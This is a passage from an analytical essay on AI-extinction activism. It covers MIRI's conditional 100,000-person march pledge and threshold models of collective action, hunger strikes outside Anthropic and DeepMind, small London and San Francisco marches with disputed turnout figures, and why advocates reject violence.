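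A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied to the 2025 writer that he would be shocked if even half of the safety staff he knew at such companies were not strongly motivated by the risk. He said that some gave up credit for their work to do what they thought mattered, and that people who only wanted to enjoy machine learning had plenty of other places to go. He was more open to suspicion of senior executives.

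Career interest is the reason the challenger can most fairly hold against a speaker, but it seldom proves that the speaker is lying. It can bias someone's judgement about tactics without reducing her fear, so that she sincerely believes the best way to prevent the disaster is the one that pays her a salary. Career interest also does little to explain why the people with the least to lose did not march. When Yudkowsky demanded in a national magazine that governments shut down the whole industry, he had no job at an AI company to protect, yet he did not ask his readers to march.

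## The pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people join

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since used the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to invite readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. With this conditional pledge, advocates can answer the challenge fairly directly by saying that they would march if enough people came with them.

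### The terms and the count

MIRI will schedule the march once 100,000 people have pledged, because it thinks a small march can send the wrong message. It aims to give at least a month's notice, unless an emergency has pushed the count over the threshold. If the count falls short, MIRI intends to put its efforts into other strategies, but it names no deadline and warns that success might take "months or years".

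The treaty would have to bind several major powers. MIRI argues that a ban in one country would not help, because developers elsewhere would continue until somebody built a machine much smarter than any human. It wants leaders to declare their support for a treaty and start drafting it now. It has some hope because countries have backed away from building extremely large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons.

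MIRI has put no date on the pledge page. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), published the day the book came out, suggested that supporters buy the book, review it, make videos about it and talk about it, but did not mention a march. Either the page did not exist yet or MIRI did not think it worth mentioning that day, when most people were paying attention. The page was up by early 2026, when its designer, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, asked for more pledges in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*.

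At that point 711 people had pledged. Raemon wanted more than 1,000, because he thought that was the fewest pledges that might convince a visitor the march could happen, and so make them more likely to join. A copy of the page from 31 May 2026 shows 1,056 pledges and 1,896 people signed up for news. In August MIRI was still inviting people to pledge, but it gave no newer figure.

Between the appeal and the end of May, 345 people pledged. If the appeal went out at the start of February, that is about 2.9 people a day, and at that rate the remaining 98,944 pledges would take about 93 years. The estimate is 118 years if the appeal went out on New Year's Day, and 72 if it went out at the end of February.

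The count may not grow at a constant rate, since people who pledge can recruit others. It grew by 49% between the two dates, which is a doubling roughly every seven months if the appeal came at the start of February. Going from 1,056 to 100,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, so at that pace the count would reach 100,000 in early 2030. Even that date is probably optimistic, because the growth followed Raemon's first appeal to a forum full of people who already worried about AI, and a repeat would probably bring in fewer pledges. If all 1,896 people who wanted news were additional supporters and every one of them pledged, about five doublings would remain.

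The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported on a public statement with about 60 times as many signatures as the march has pledges. Even if all the signers had pledged, the march would still be about a third short of the 100,000 it needs. The gap is weak evidence about how strongly the signers feel, because most of them may never have heard of the march, and signing takes a minute while going to Washington means paying a fare and giving up a weekend.

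### How a conditional pledge works

A march is a standard example of a collective action problem. A woman in Denver who would gladly join 100,000 marchers in Washington, but expects to find only forty, will think the flight a waste of money and stay home. If 100,000 people reason the same way, nobody goes, and their expectation of a tiny turnout proves correct.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such crowds form or fail to form. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before she will join. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts marching alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins her, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are marching.

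If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first marcher still sets out, but nobody is willing to be the second, so she marches alone. The two crowds want almost exactly the same things, but an observer who judged them by turnout would call one passionate and the other indifferent.

Low turnout is weak evidence of insincerity because it doesn't show how many people would march if others joined them. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that far more people were hanging around nearby than had marched, and frames the question as "How do we get the audience to start dancing?"

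A conditional pledge lets people reveal their thresholds before anyone has to march. Suppose the 100 people in the crowd where only one person marched were each asked to promise to march if all the others did. Nobody has a threshold above 99, so everyone could sign without fear of marching alone, and all 100 would march.

The organiser still has to choose the right number for the pledge. The table shows how many people would end up marching in four groups of 100. It assumes that people sign whenever the promised crowd is large enough for them, and that those who did not sign can still join once they see others marching.

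| Crowd of 100 people | No pledge | Pledge set at 50 | Pledge set at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0, 1, 2 … 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with the 1 raised to 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 people have a threshold of 40, and 50 would never march | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A high threshold reassures cautious people, as in the third crowd, but it can also prevent a smaller march that people would have joined, as in the fourth. Because MIRI offers only one threshold, it can't tell from the count which kind of crowd it has. If the total stuck at 20,000, MIRI would know that 20,000 people were willing to march among 100,000, but not how many of them would march among 20,000. It could find out by asking signers how large a march would have to be for them to join. MIRI could then look for the largest number *n* for which at least *n* people would join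 a march of *n*.

Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional pause has the same structure as the pledge. In both cases, the conditional promise removes the risk of going first, which for a company is losing ground to its rivals and for a marcher is losing a weekend. The march's condition is easier to verify, because anybody can count a crowd, while checking that a rival has stopped training a model takes inspectors.

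The pledge gives someone less reason to join if she would be happy for the march to go ahead without her. If 120,000 people have signed and she stays home, 119,999 remain. Her signature decides whether the march happens only if exactly 99,999 others sign. MIRI overstates the effect of the condition when it tells people that "you can be sure your presence will count". She can be sure of joining a large crowd, but it would look the same without her.

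The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger device for such cases, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays each signer a small sum if the threshold is not met. Signing is then worthwhile whether the project succeeds or fails. MIRI offers no such payment, and one would be awkward for a march. At $5 a head, a campaign that stalled just below 100,000 would cost MIRI about $500,000, and some people would sign for the $5, hoping the march never happened. MIRI would also have to set a deadline to know when to pay.

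Raemon says that signing takes 30 seconds. In the simple model, everyone who would march among 100,000 people should therefore sign at once, whatever the counter shows. Only about 1,000 have signed. Perhaps few people know about the page, few would march even in a crowd that large, or many don't bother to sign up for something that looks unlikely to happen. Raemon hoped that passing 1,000 signatures would lead more and more people to sign. That assumes the third explanation matters a good deal, and that people hesitate to sign early for much the same reason they hesitate to march early.

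An advocate who says she stays at home because small marches are useless can also use the pledge to back up that claim, since signing takes half a minute. If she knows about the pledge, wants the treaty and still has not signed, she needs a different reason for staying at home. Signing proves very little, though, because it is so easy that an insincere person might do it too.

### From pledges to people in the street

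People sign the pledge without knowing when the march will be. One person on the LessWrong thread objected that even with 30 days' notice, he could attend on fewer than half of all possible dates. Raemon replied that the march would be among the more important things he did that month or year, so he expected to rearrange his other plans. He liked the idea of a button for people who were 80% likely to come, or who would make an honest effort, but thought it would make the page too complicated.

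He expects most signers to mean something like that anyway, except for some people in his own circle, the "rationalists" around LessWrong, who take their word "abnormally seriously". If he is right, the share of signers who would turn up will fall as the pledge spreads beyond this circle to people who take it less seriously.

If 80% of 100,000 signers came, 80,000 people would march, and if half came, 50,000 would. At the lower rate, MIRI would need 200,000 pledges to get 100,000 marchers. Some of the difference might be made up by people who never signed but heard about the march once it had a date, or who came with a friend. No one has held a march on this subject near this scale, so these turnout rates are guesses.

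The count may be slightly too high. Someone who believed he was the first outsider to sign up said he had entered his name and email address twice and did not know whether the system would catch the duplicate.

### What the march is meant to achieve

Raemon says he designed the page but has no other part in MIRI's decisions about the march. His own reason for wanting 100,000 people in Washington is to show that extinction from AI is "not a fringe concern". Someone who spoke out about it would then represent a large number of people instead of being a lonely dissident.

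The message is for officials and for people who already agree but are keeping quiet. The officials who have told Soares in private that they are worried have thresholds too. A senator who would be the fifth to call for a treaty but not the first is in the same position as the woman in Denver, and a large crowd might persuade the senator that it is safe to speak. Research on earlier protests could help show whether crowds move officials in this way.

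MIRI cares so much about size because the march is meant to show that concern is widespread, and a gathering of forty people may suggest that few share it. Small protests make more sense for embarrassing a company outside its offices or helping volunteers find one another.

Raemon also preferred trying for one huge march to building up to it through smaller ones. He would gladly attend one protest, but the thought of attending several tired him, and he assumed other people would also find one big request easier to accept. Americans already had plenty to be outraged about, so he thought a campaign might stand out if its organisers promised not to keep demanding attention. He feared that a long campaign would drift into general hostility to technology, become more polarising, and make claims that politicians would rightly discount. A pledge also lets the organisers find out whether a big march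 is possible before they do most of the work.

The last of these reasons is the best, because it follows from how the pledge works. The others are guesses about what people will tolerate. PauseAI's volunteers attend protest after protest, so at least some people do not share Raemon's preference for protesting only once, though there may be too few of them to fill the National Mall.

### The objections on LessWrong

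One commenter doubted that small protests send the wrong message, and pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike began with one 15-year-old girl. He acknowledged that the example is weak because nobody would have heard of her if the strike had failed. But he added that if tiny marches damaged a cause, its opponents would stage them. He concluded that small events send no message to the public and may be useful in other ways.

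He later noted that Raemon had already dealt with the point. Raemon's view is milder than MIRI's, since he says only that small protests may not be worth the effort. Thunberg's example shows that a tiny protest need not ruin a cause. It is less helpful as a model for a march on Washington, which people have to travel to, because a pupil anywhere could copy her school strike the following week without travelling, and each copy made the next one easier.

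Another commenter wanted a lower threshold of 10,000, perhaps for a march in San Francisco. He argued that a march of that size would get into the news and encourage supporters, so the next might attract 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. He gave the example of the Moscow protests after the disputed 2011 elections. By his estimate, the first big rally drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second drew 100,000 to 200,000. He said the second was larger because people had seen that it was safe to go.

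Raemon first answered that marches of 10,000 would achieve roughly nothing, then withdrew the remark. He accepted that movements more commonly grow through smaller protests, but expected this to take much more effort. He thought getting AI safety people to turn up once was a different kind of task from winning over a substantial part of the general public. He would have to recruit strangers and call in favours from famous people to find even 10,000 marchers, and he did not want to use up those favours on a practice march. He also noted that the Russian example begins at about the size he hoped to reach.

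That last reply is fair, but the rest of his case depends on his guess, for which he gave no figures, that a march of 100,000 takes about as much work as a march of 10,000. That may be true of arranging speakers, permits and celebrities, but it seems unlikely for recruiting, since each marcher has to hear about the event, agree with it and pay the fare. Smaller protests can also grow. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, protests in London grew from a few dozen people to about 300 in eight months, though that is still far below either number.

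One person on the thread was willing to drop everything and fly to Washington for a crowd of 100,000 but did not think he would for 10,000. He wondered whether he was anchoring on the number MIRI had chosen, and suggested judging a threshold by how many people it attracts, whether it is achievable and whether the resulting march would impress world leaders. A lower threshold is easier to reach but less likely to impress them. Someone else proposed adding local pledges to the national one for people who are willing to march but not to fly.

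**San Francisco, New York or London.** Most people who work on AI safety live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and one commenter thought a few thousand people in the Bay Area would register immediately. He also mentioned New York, and noted that it was then easier for Americans to travel to Europe than the reverse. Another argued that many more people will march in their own city on a weekend than will cross the country, and that 100,000 marchers would make the news even "in the middle of the desert".

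Raemon replied that the point is to send a message to people in Washington. He doubted that more than a few thousand people from any one city would come, so he thought nearly all of the 100,000 marchers would have to travel, and it would be odd to ask 90,000 people to fly to San Francisco to demand a treaty. One of his critics changed his mind, deciding that San Francisco would attract pledges sooner but that more people in total would probably travel to Washington.

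The disagreement about where to march is partly about how large the march should be. A few thousand local people are a small part of a crowd of 100,000 but a large part of a crowd of 10,000, so anyone who wants to start with 10,000 has good reason to prefer San Francisco. The choice of place also depends on the demand. Raemon saw little sense in a protest that asks each AI company to stop on its own, but Stop the AI Race asks them to stop together, which makes the companies' offices a natural place to protest.

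On the pledge page, MIRI's prediction of extinction begins with the words "we believe". One commenter liked the idea of the march and thought there was a decent chance he would go, but he complained that the sentence seemed to speak for everyone who attended. He put the probability of extinction below 50%. He also rejected the claim that a ban in one country is useless, because he thought the American government could greatly lower the risk by slowing development for a few months to a year at the right moment.

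Raemon partly agreed. He thought MIRI should reword the page to state its own beliefs and then add that people might have many reasons to support the march. He would have called a ban in one country "not very useful", and took the sentence as MIRI's way of showing that it was not naive. He also thought a national ban was harder to win support for than a worldwide one, because most people would see a national ban as giving away a lead for nothing.

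A second commenter had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that others who disagreed with it would not pledge. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares do want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, so the slogan "Don't build it" is short for "Don't build it yet".

These objections seem only partly right to me if the aim is to keep the few people who already agree, but they are much stronger if the aim is to get 100,000 people to march.

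Scott Alexander, who puts the risk below 25%, could sincerely want a treaty and still be unable to say "we believe" with everybody else. Raemon guessed that a protest this large needs to include people with a wider range of views. He had suggested a different slogan to MIRI, "Build an Off Switch", which would ask governments only to make a later halt possible.

MIRI's bluntness reflects its view, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, that the public is sick of carefully tested language and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. The opposite worry is that a broader coalition will make the demand less clear. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, for instance, expresses optimism about AI apart from the danger of extinction and dismisses some of the other complaints against it as dumb. The number of pledges is weak evidence for either side, since MIRI has hardly promoted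 the page and has not tried another wording.

By 31 May MIRI had made one change toward what the critics wanted. The text that Raemon copied into his appeal offered people news of the main march only. The later version also offered news of other marches in their area, but it still included the "we believe" sentences.

A commenter noted that, as of February 2026, PauseAI had apparently neither endorsed the march nor helped plan it, even though PauseAI had run protests before and MIRI, as far as he knew, had not. He wondered whether one group thought the other was badly run, or whether MIRI was waiting for more pledges before asking for endorsements.

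The two groups do not behave like rivals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, PauseAI announced readings of MIRI's book in four countries, at which people could begin to speak up for a treaty. MIRI lists PauseAI among the organisations doing similar work. Michael Trazzi, the organiser of Stop the AI Race, writes in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that Soares has also spoken at one of that group's protests.

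MIRI and PauseAI have still not combined their efforts on the march. *PauseCon US*, PauseAI's call for volunteers to come to Washington in 2026, set out a plan to train them, send them to the offices of their representatives and senators, and finish with the group's largest demonstration yet, outside the Capitol. Volunteers willing to travel to Washington to lobby Congress are the most likely to sign MIRI's pledge. A joint appeal to them would take almost no effort, so the commenter's question was a good one even if his darker explanations were wrong.

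### Does the page exist mainly to answer the question?

The same commenter suspected that the page was mainly a reply to the challenge. He offered this as an observation rather than a criticism, and admitted that he had not organised any marches himself. He cited MIRI's dismissal of mass campaigning for many years, and said that when it advertised for communications staff in December 2025, it seemed more interested in persuading the public than in getting people to march.

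MIRI's history gives him some support. MIRI (2025) says its main focus was technical research from 2000 to about 2022, and describes its work since then as raising an alarm. Its requests to supporters also suggest that the march has not been a priority. It left the march out of its suggestions on the day the book came out. MIRI (2026) opened its March newsletter by asking readers to buy tickets for a documentary, *The AI Doc*. It also reminded them how much they had done to make the book a bestseller, so MIRI knew that its supporters would act together when asked.

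Other evidence counts against the suspicion. By August, MIRI was asking visitors to its "get involved" page to do just two things: contact their representatives and pledge to march. The march page also has a public counter, which Raemon had already added when somebody on the thread asked for one. An organisation that wanted only an excuse would do better to hide the number, because the counter lets critics see that about 1,000 people have pledged out of the 100,000 MIRI is waiting for.

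Raemon's account fits the facts better than the commenter's. He wrote that "conditional kickstarters are cheap" and that MIRI might later decide to push hard for the march. On this account, the page is an option that MIRI is keeping open and has not yet tried to use. MIRI (2025) told donors that with more money it hoped to try "a range of experiments" to alert people to the danger and help them make a difference. A march would fit that description, but so would many other things.

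MIRI could still be sincere even if the commenter is right about the motive. A group that is asked why it isn't marching can honestly answer by stating the terms on which it would march, as long as it intends to keep to them. The page would be an excuse only if MIRI did not expect to hold the march or did not want to.

The suspicion would look weak if MIRI employed someone to raise the count, published a deadline, or budgeted for permits and stewards. It would look much stronger if the count reached 50,000 and nobody at MIRI had begun to plan. The easiest test is for MIRI to put the pledge at the top of a newsletter, as it did with the film tickets, and to ask PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute to do the same. If the count then stayed near 1,000, MIRI could no longer blame a lack of publicity, and would have to consider a lower threshold, a different demand or one of its other strategies.

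## Hunger strikes and marches of a few hundred, September 2025 to July 2026

Some advocates acted without waiting for 100,000 people. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, put a folding chair outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and stopped eating. "We are in an emergency," he wrote two days later. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Sceptics had been asking advocates to act that way, and over the next eleven months a few hundred people tried, a handful by fasting and the rest by marching.

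### Three men who stopped eating

Reichstadter lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025), he gave a security guard a letter asking to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to halt the worldwide AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Anthropic had not publicly responded two weeks into the fast.

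Michaël Trazzi, then 29, began a similar fast outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him from Amsterdam on the third day. Waite (2025) interviewed both men for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. Trazzi had worked in AI for three years, mostly on safety and alignment. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI because he decided that the main problem was the companies' haste rather than a technical one. Trazzi fainted and ended his fast after six days on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued.

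Sheremet put the same challenge to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sheremet thought that "if you say something like that, your actions match". Hassabis has the same defence as an advocate who stays at home. He can believe in the danger and still think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Trazzi designed his demand to answer that defence.

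Waite reports that some researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices stopped to talk to the strikers, but many more walked past with their eyes on the floor. A student who lived nearby said he had never seen anyone, least of all a tech worker, protest outside Google or Facebook. Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the strike. In his post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he listed coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and said that DeepMind employees had supported him internally.

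Trazzi meant the film partly as an answer to Mikhail Samin, who had criticised the strikes at the time. Samin argued that a hunger strike works if it has a just demand, a sensible strategy, supporters, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain. He did not think a few outsiders could force AI companies into that choice, and he urged the strikers not to risk their lives. Trazzi replied that the criticism applied more to Reichstadter than to him, because he was asking Hassabis only for a reasonable public statement. He added that he would not have been there without Reichstadter's example.

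A long fast is strong evidence of sincerity, because very few people would go without food for two weeks on a pavement over a danger they did not believe in. Reichstadter is evidently sincere, but he is also much readier than most people to stop eating for a cause. He had already fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. His fast over AI is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary person with the same fear would do.

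### What a conditional pause asks for

Trazzi's opening statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, called on DeepMind's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. Within days he was asking only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies, in China as well as the West, did the same. He told Waite he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might actually agree to in the next couple of weeks.

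Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi went on to lead, makes the same demand of the chief executive of every major AI company. Under this conditional pause, companies would stop training larger and more capable systems, but people could keep using existing ones. The group wants the researchers to move to narrower applications of AI and to alignment and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

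A company gives up very little by promising to pause once every other company has paused, because the promise binds only the last one still racing. If five companies make the promise and three pause, the other two can carry on without breaking their word, since each is still waiting for the other. All five could also keep racing forever without breaking their promises. MIRI's pledge doesn't have this gap, because it takes effect once enough people have promised to march, without anyone having to march first. A pause would also need somebody to set a date and send inspectors.

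Samin also objected that the companies would almost certainly not all stop unless the American government ordered them to, so he thought Trazzi should ask DeepMind to call for such an order. Another forum member replied that Trazzi's demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it without giving anything up, knowing the others would refuse, and the campaign would get a publicity win. Trazzi described the statement he wanted from DeepMind as a first step towards a coordinated halt, ideally under an international agreement.

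The demand is still worth making. Each company can now excuse itself by saying that its rivals would never stop. If all of them said publicly that they would stop together, none could use that excuse, and a government that wanted to arrange a pause would know it had their consent. But a company risks little by agreeing, so its agreement is weak evidence that it would keep its word once a pause began to cost it money.

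British campaigners ask for a slightly fuller promise, which they call a "pause in principle". PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, an event page for a march in London, defines it as support for a pause in which every other player stops at the same time and independent auditors check that companies and countries are honouring a treaty. This definition specifies when the pause would start and who would check it, but the pause would have to wait for governments.

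### Did the pressure move Hassabis?

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. Stop the AI Race mentions the answer on its website. PauseAI UK told supporters that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI should need only "a bit more pressure" and that "the next win" shouldn't take long, so its organisers evidently counted Hassabis as a win.

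The timing is consistent with the organisers' claim. Four months earlier, a man had gone on hunger strike outside Hassabis's office to get almost this statement, and Trazzi says that a close colleague of Hassabis passed his letter on. But in the full answer, reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Hassabis went on to say that he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that it was "always my dream" for the companies to collaborate scientifically as human-level AI came close. This counts against the claim, because he would probably have given Chang the same answer if nobody had fasted.

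Other executives at Davos said similar things. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* quotes Amodei as agreeing with Hassabis that a slower pace would be better for the world. Amodei explained that he would not act alone because it is so hard to get an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, suggested that AI's rollout might have to slow to avoid civil unrest.

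The strikers may have had a more indirect effect. Chang's question has the same form as Trazzi's demand, and if his campaign prompted her to ask it, the campaign deserves credit for getting Hassabis to answer in public, though only Chang could confirm that. Hassabis also gave less than Trazzi had asked for. He said he thought he would advocate a pause, but did not commit DeepMind to one.

By the summer the companies had moved closer to supporting a conditional slowdown. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it would help build systems to verify a pause. If those systems existed, the institute expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that in July Hassabis proposed an American standards body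 that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown.

By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the new momentum to unsettling leaps in AI capabilities that summer. Those leaps could explain the momentum without the protests, though the protesters may have helped by having a simple demand ready when the companies' own staff became alarmed.

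### Marching in London, San Francisco and Washington

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through King's Cross, London, with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms of existing AI products and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. They started outside OpenAI's office and walked past the offices of Meta, DeepMind and Google. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) demanded that every chief executive agree in principle to a pause, and used Hassabis's Davos answer to argue that the others could follow. After the march people had a hot meal and held an assembly, where they discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

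Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Financial Express (2026) reported that the July crowd included students and people who work in AI, and that the companies had not directly responded to the group's demands.

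Advocates had also marched in Washington, though on a far smaller scale than MIRI has in mind. PauseAI DC organised a march calling for the State Department to begin negotiating an AI treaty. The march had a permit, blocked no traffic and ended with speeches at the department. The event page is undated, but a copy from January 2026 lists the march as past. The organisers promised sunscreen, so it probably didn't take place in winter.

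In 2026 PauseAI's American branch brought volunteers to Washington for a conference, and the organiser of the treaty march ran a rally for them outside the Capitol. At least sixty of them met congressional staff. One was a MIRI employee who had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had never been to a protest before. The employee joined this much smaller crowd although MIRI itself is waiting for 100,000 marchers.

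### Why the counts differ

Accounts of the London march disagree on whether it was a small gathering or a large demonstration. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) is a hostile column in The Spectator. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) is an admiring account by one of the group's volunteers. *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), a reporter's account for MIT Technology Review, falls between them.

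| March | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | 100 at the opening rally | Evans |
| London, 28 February | a couple of hundred | *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* |
| London, 28 February | about 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| London, 28 February | more than 300 | PauseAI |
| London, 28 February | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
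| London, 28 February | thousands | Extinction Rebellion UK |
| San Francisco, 21 March | about 150 | one of the speakers |
| San Francisco, 21 March | nearly 200 | Trazzi, in The Financial Express |
| San Francisco, 11 July | low hundreds | Sloan |
| San Francisco, 11 July | over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| San Francisco, 11 July | about 400 | The Financial Express |

Several of these people counted different things. Evans described the crowd before it set off, so he left out anyone who joined along the way. Pull the Plug counted everyone who came at any time, including those at the assembly, which gives a higher number than counting the crowd at its fullest. Organisers also prefer higher figures than hostile columnists do. One marcher guessed 300 and was 80% confident that the true figure lay between 200 and 500, a range that includes every London figure except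 the lowest and the highest.

The highest is surely wrong. The organisers had every reason to claim thousands of marchers if they could, and they claimed about 300.

The spread in turnout figures matters more for San Francisco. If 400 people marched in July, turnout had at least doubled since March, but if only a little over 200 did, it had barely changed. London offers better evidence that small protests lead to bigger ones.

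The only figure for the treaty march in Washington is still the seven people on the event page, and online registrations can fall far below turnout. At one point before the London march, a PauseAI event page showed 24 people going, less than a tenth of the number who came. The Washington march may also have been much larger than its page showed, or only seven people may have walked down the National Mall.

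### What the small marches conveyed

The London marchers came for different reasons. *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* lists concerns ranging from online slop and abusive images to killer robots and human extinction, and describes a woman with a billboard on her head that read "WHO WILL BE WHOSE TOOL?" Three picture-book authors and illustrators told Transformer that AI was scraping their work and replacing them. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices hardly mentioned AI in a speech at the march.

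Extinction was easy to miss among the other concerns. The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK wrote about data centres, jobs, creativity, surveillance and war, but never mentioned that AI might kill everyone. When a passing lawyer asked her what she feared most, she began with the energy and water that data centres use because that was easier to explain to a stranger. At the assembly afterwards, three of the six people at one table worried mainly about extinction. People at another table said the only thing they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

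Organisers have a good reason to accept this mixture. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that jobs and human relationships rank higher. A march that admitted only people who fear extinction would be smaller, and newspapers might not cover it.

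But each half of the London coalition put off some of the other half. The marcher who guessed 300 had come because of extinction, and thought most of the speeches were dumb and the mood was one of general hostility to big tech. This marcher might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one run jointly with a group they disliked. On the other side, sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* about "doomer" rhetoric, and thought that speakers who called AI transformative were helping to hype it.

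*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the London march a great success of coalition building and says the two groups came in equal numbers. Another participant guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If there were 300 marchers, 150 were PauseAI supporters by the first account and 75 by the second. The San Francisco march in March was smaller, but according to one of its speakers, most of the people there thought AI quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. It may therefore have drawn more people who fear extinction, the group the challenge is about, than the London march did.

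Many of them had not come to earlier protests by PauseAI. The speaker was unsure what had changed, but suggested the timing and the branding. Posters and flyers seemed to have done little, since almost everybody had come because they knew somebody else who was going. This fits the idea that people stay at home until others go, though a few friends may persuade someone whom a crowd of strangers would not.

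The marches were often cheerful, despite their message. In London a cyclist playing Daft Punk rode at the back. In San Francisco in July there was a marching band, and Sloan found the atmosphere "goofy and polite", although Trazzi also led the crowd in swearing at Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People who are afraid are often glad of company, so the cheerfulness need not mean that the marchers doubted the danger. The marches also had sadder moments. In March Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, came straight from his son's birthday party. He imagined telling the boy years later about the adults who had protested so that he could grow up.

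Several participants valued the company more than any effect on bystanders. The London marcher who disliked the speeches still enjoyed walking among people who did not want humanity to kill itself. The MIRI employee at the Capitol saw little sign that the rally had caught anyone's attention in a city with many protests, but he thought it helped turn the volunteers into a group, and he came away more willing to attend others. This helps a movement whose members mostly know one another online, but it does not address MIRI's worry, which is about people outside the marches.

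Press coverage gives limited support to the worry that small marches send the wrong message. Evans mocked the London marchers, but most reporters compared the event with earlier AI protests, which made it look large, and did not ask why only 300 people had come if they feared the end of the world. *One year of PauseAI UK* also lists coverage in The Independent and The Wall Street Journal.

A Saturday march of 300 people may not be the best way to reach the public. A single YouTube video that the British campaign group ControlAI paid for drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But watching a video requires no action and doesn't show viewers how many others care. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in July, said that demonstrations alone might not bring change but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

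### Why believers do not turn to violence

Once advocates had fasted and marched, a critic who wanted more proof had to ask for something more drastic. The harshest version of the challenge is that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would attack the people or machines building it. One forum commenter argued from expected value that if the chance of doom is very high, any action that prevents or slows it is worth taking. He did not recommend violence, but thought advocates were inconsistent in not discussing it. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had discussed it repeatedly.

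In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". It also reports that a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared on a Substack account bearing the suspect's name.

The post suggests that the suspect knew the book, but so did many people who have attacked nobody. The book calls for a treaty between governments, and its website asks readers to march peacefully. Lehane's accusation could still be partly right. If advocates tell millions of people that a few named executives are about to kill everyone, one or two listeners may take it as permission for violence, whatever else the advocates say. Advocates therefore have reason to reject violence loudly and be cautious about chants against individuals, but not to stop giving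 the warning if it is true.

They oppose violence first because they think it is wrong. Most people think it is wrong to kill or maim someone even for a good end, and an advocate can share this view however frightened she is. She objects to AI companies because they risk people's lives without their consent, and someone who firebombs a house does the same to whoever is inside.

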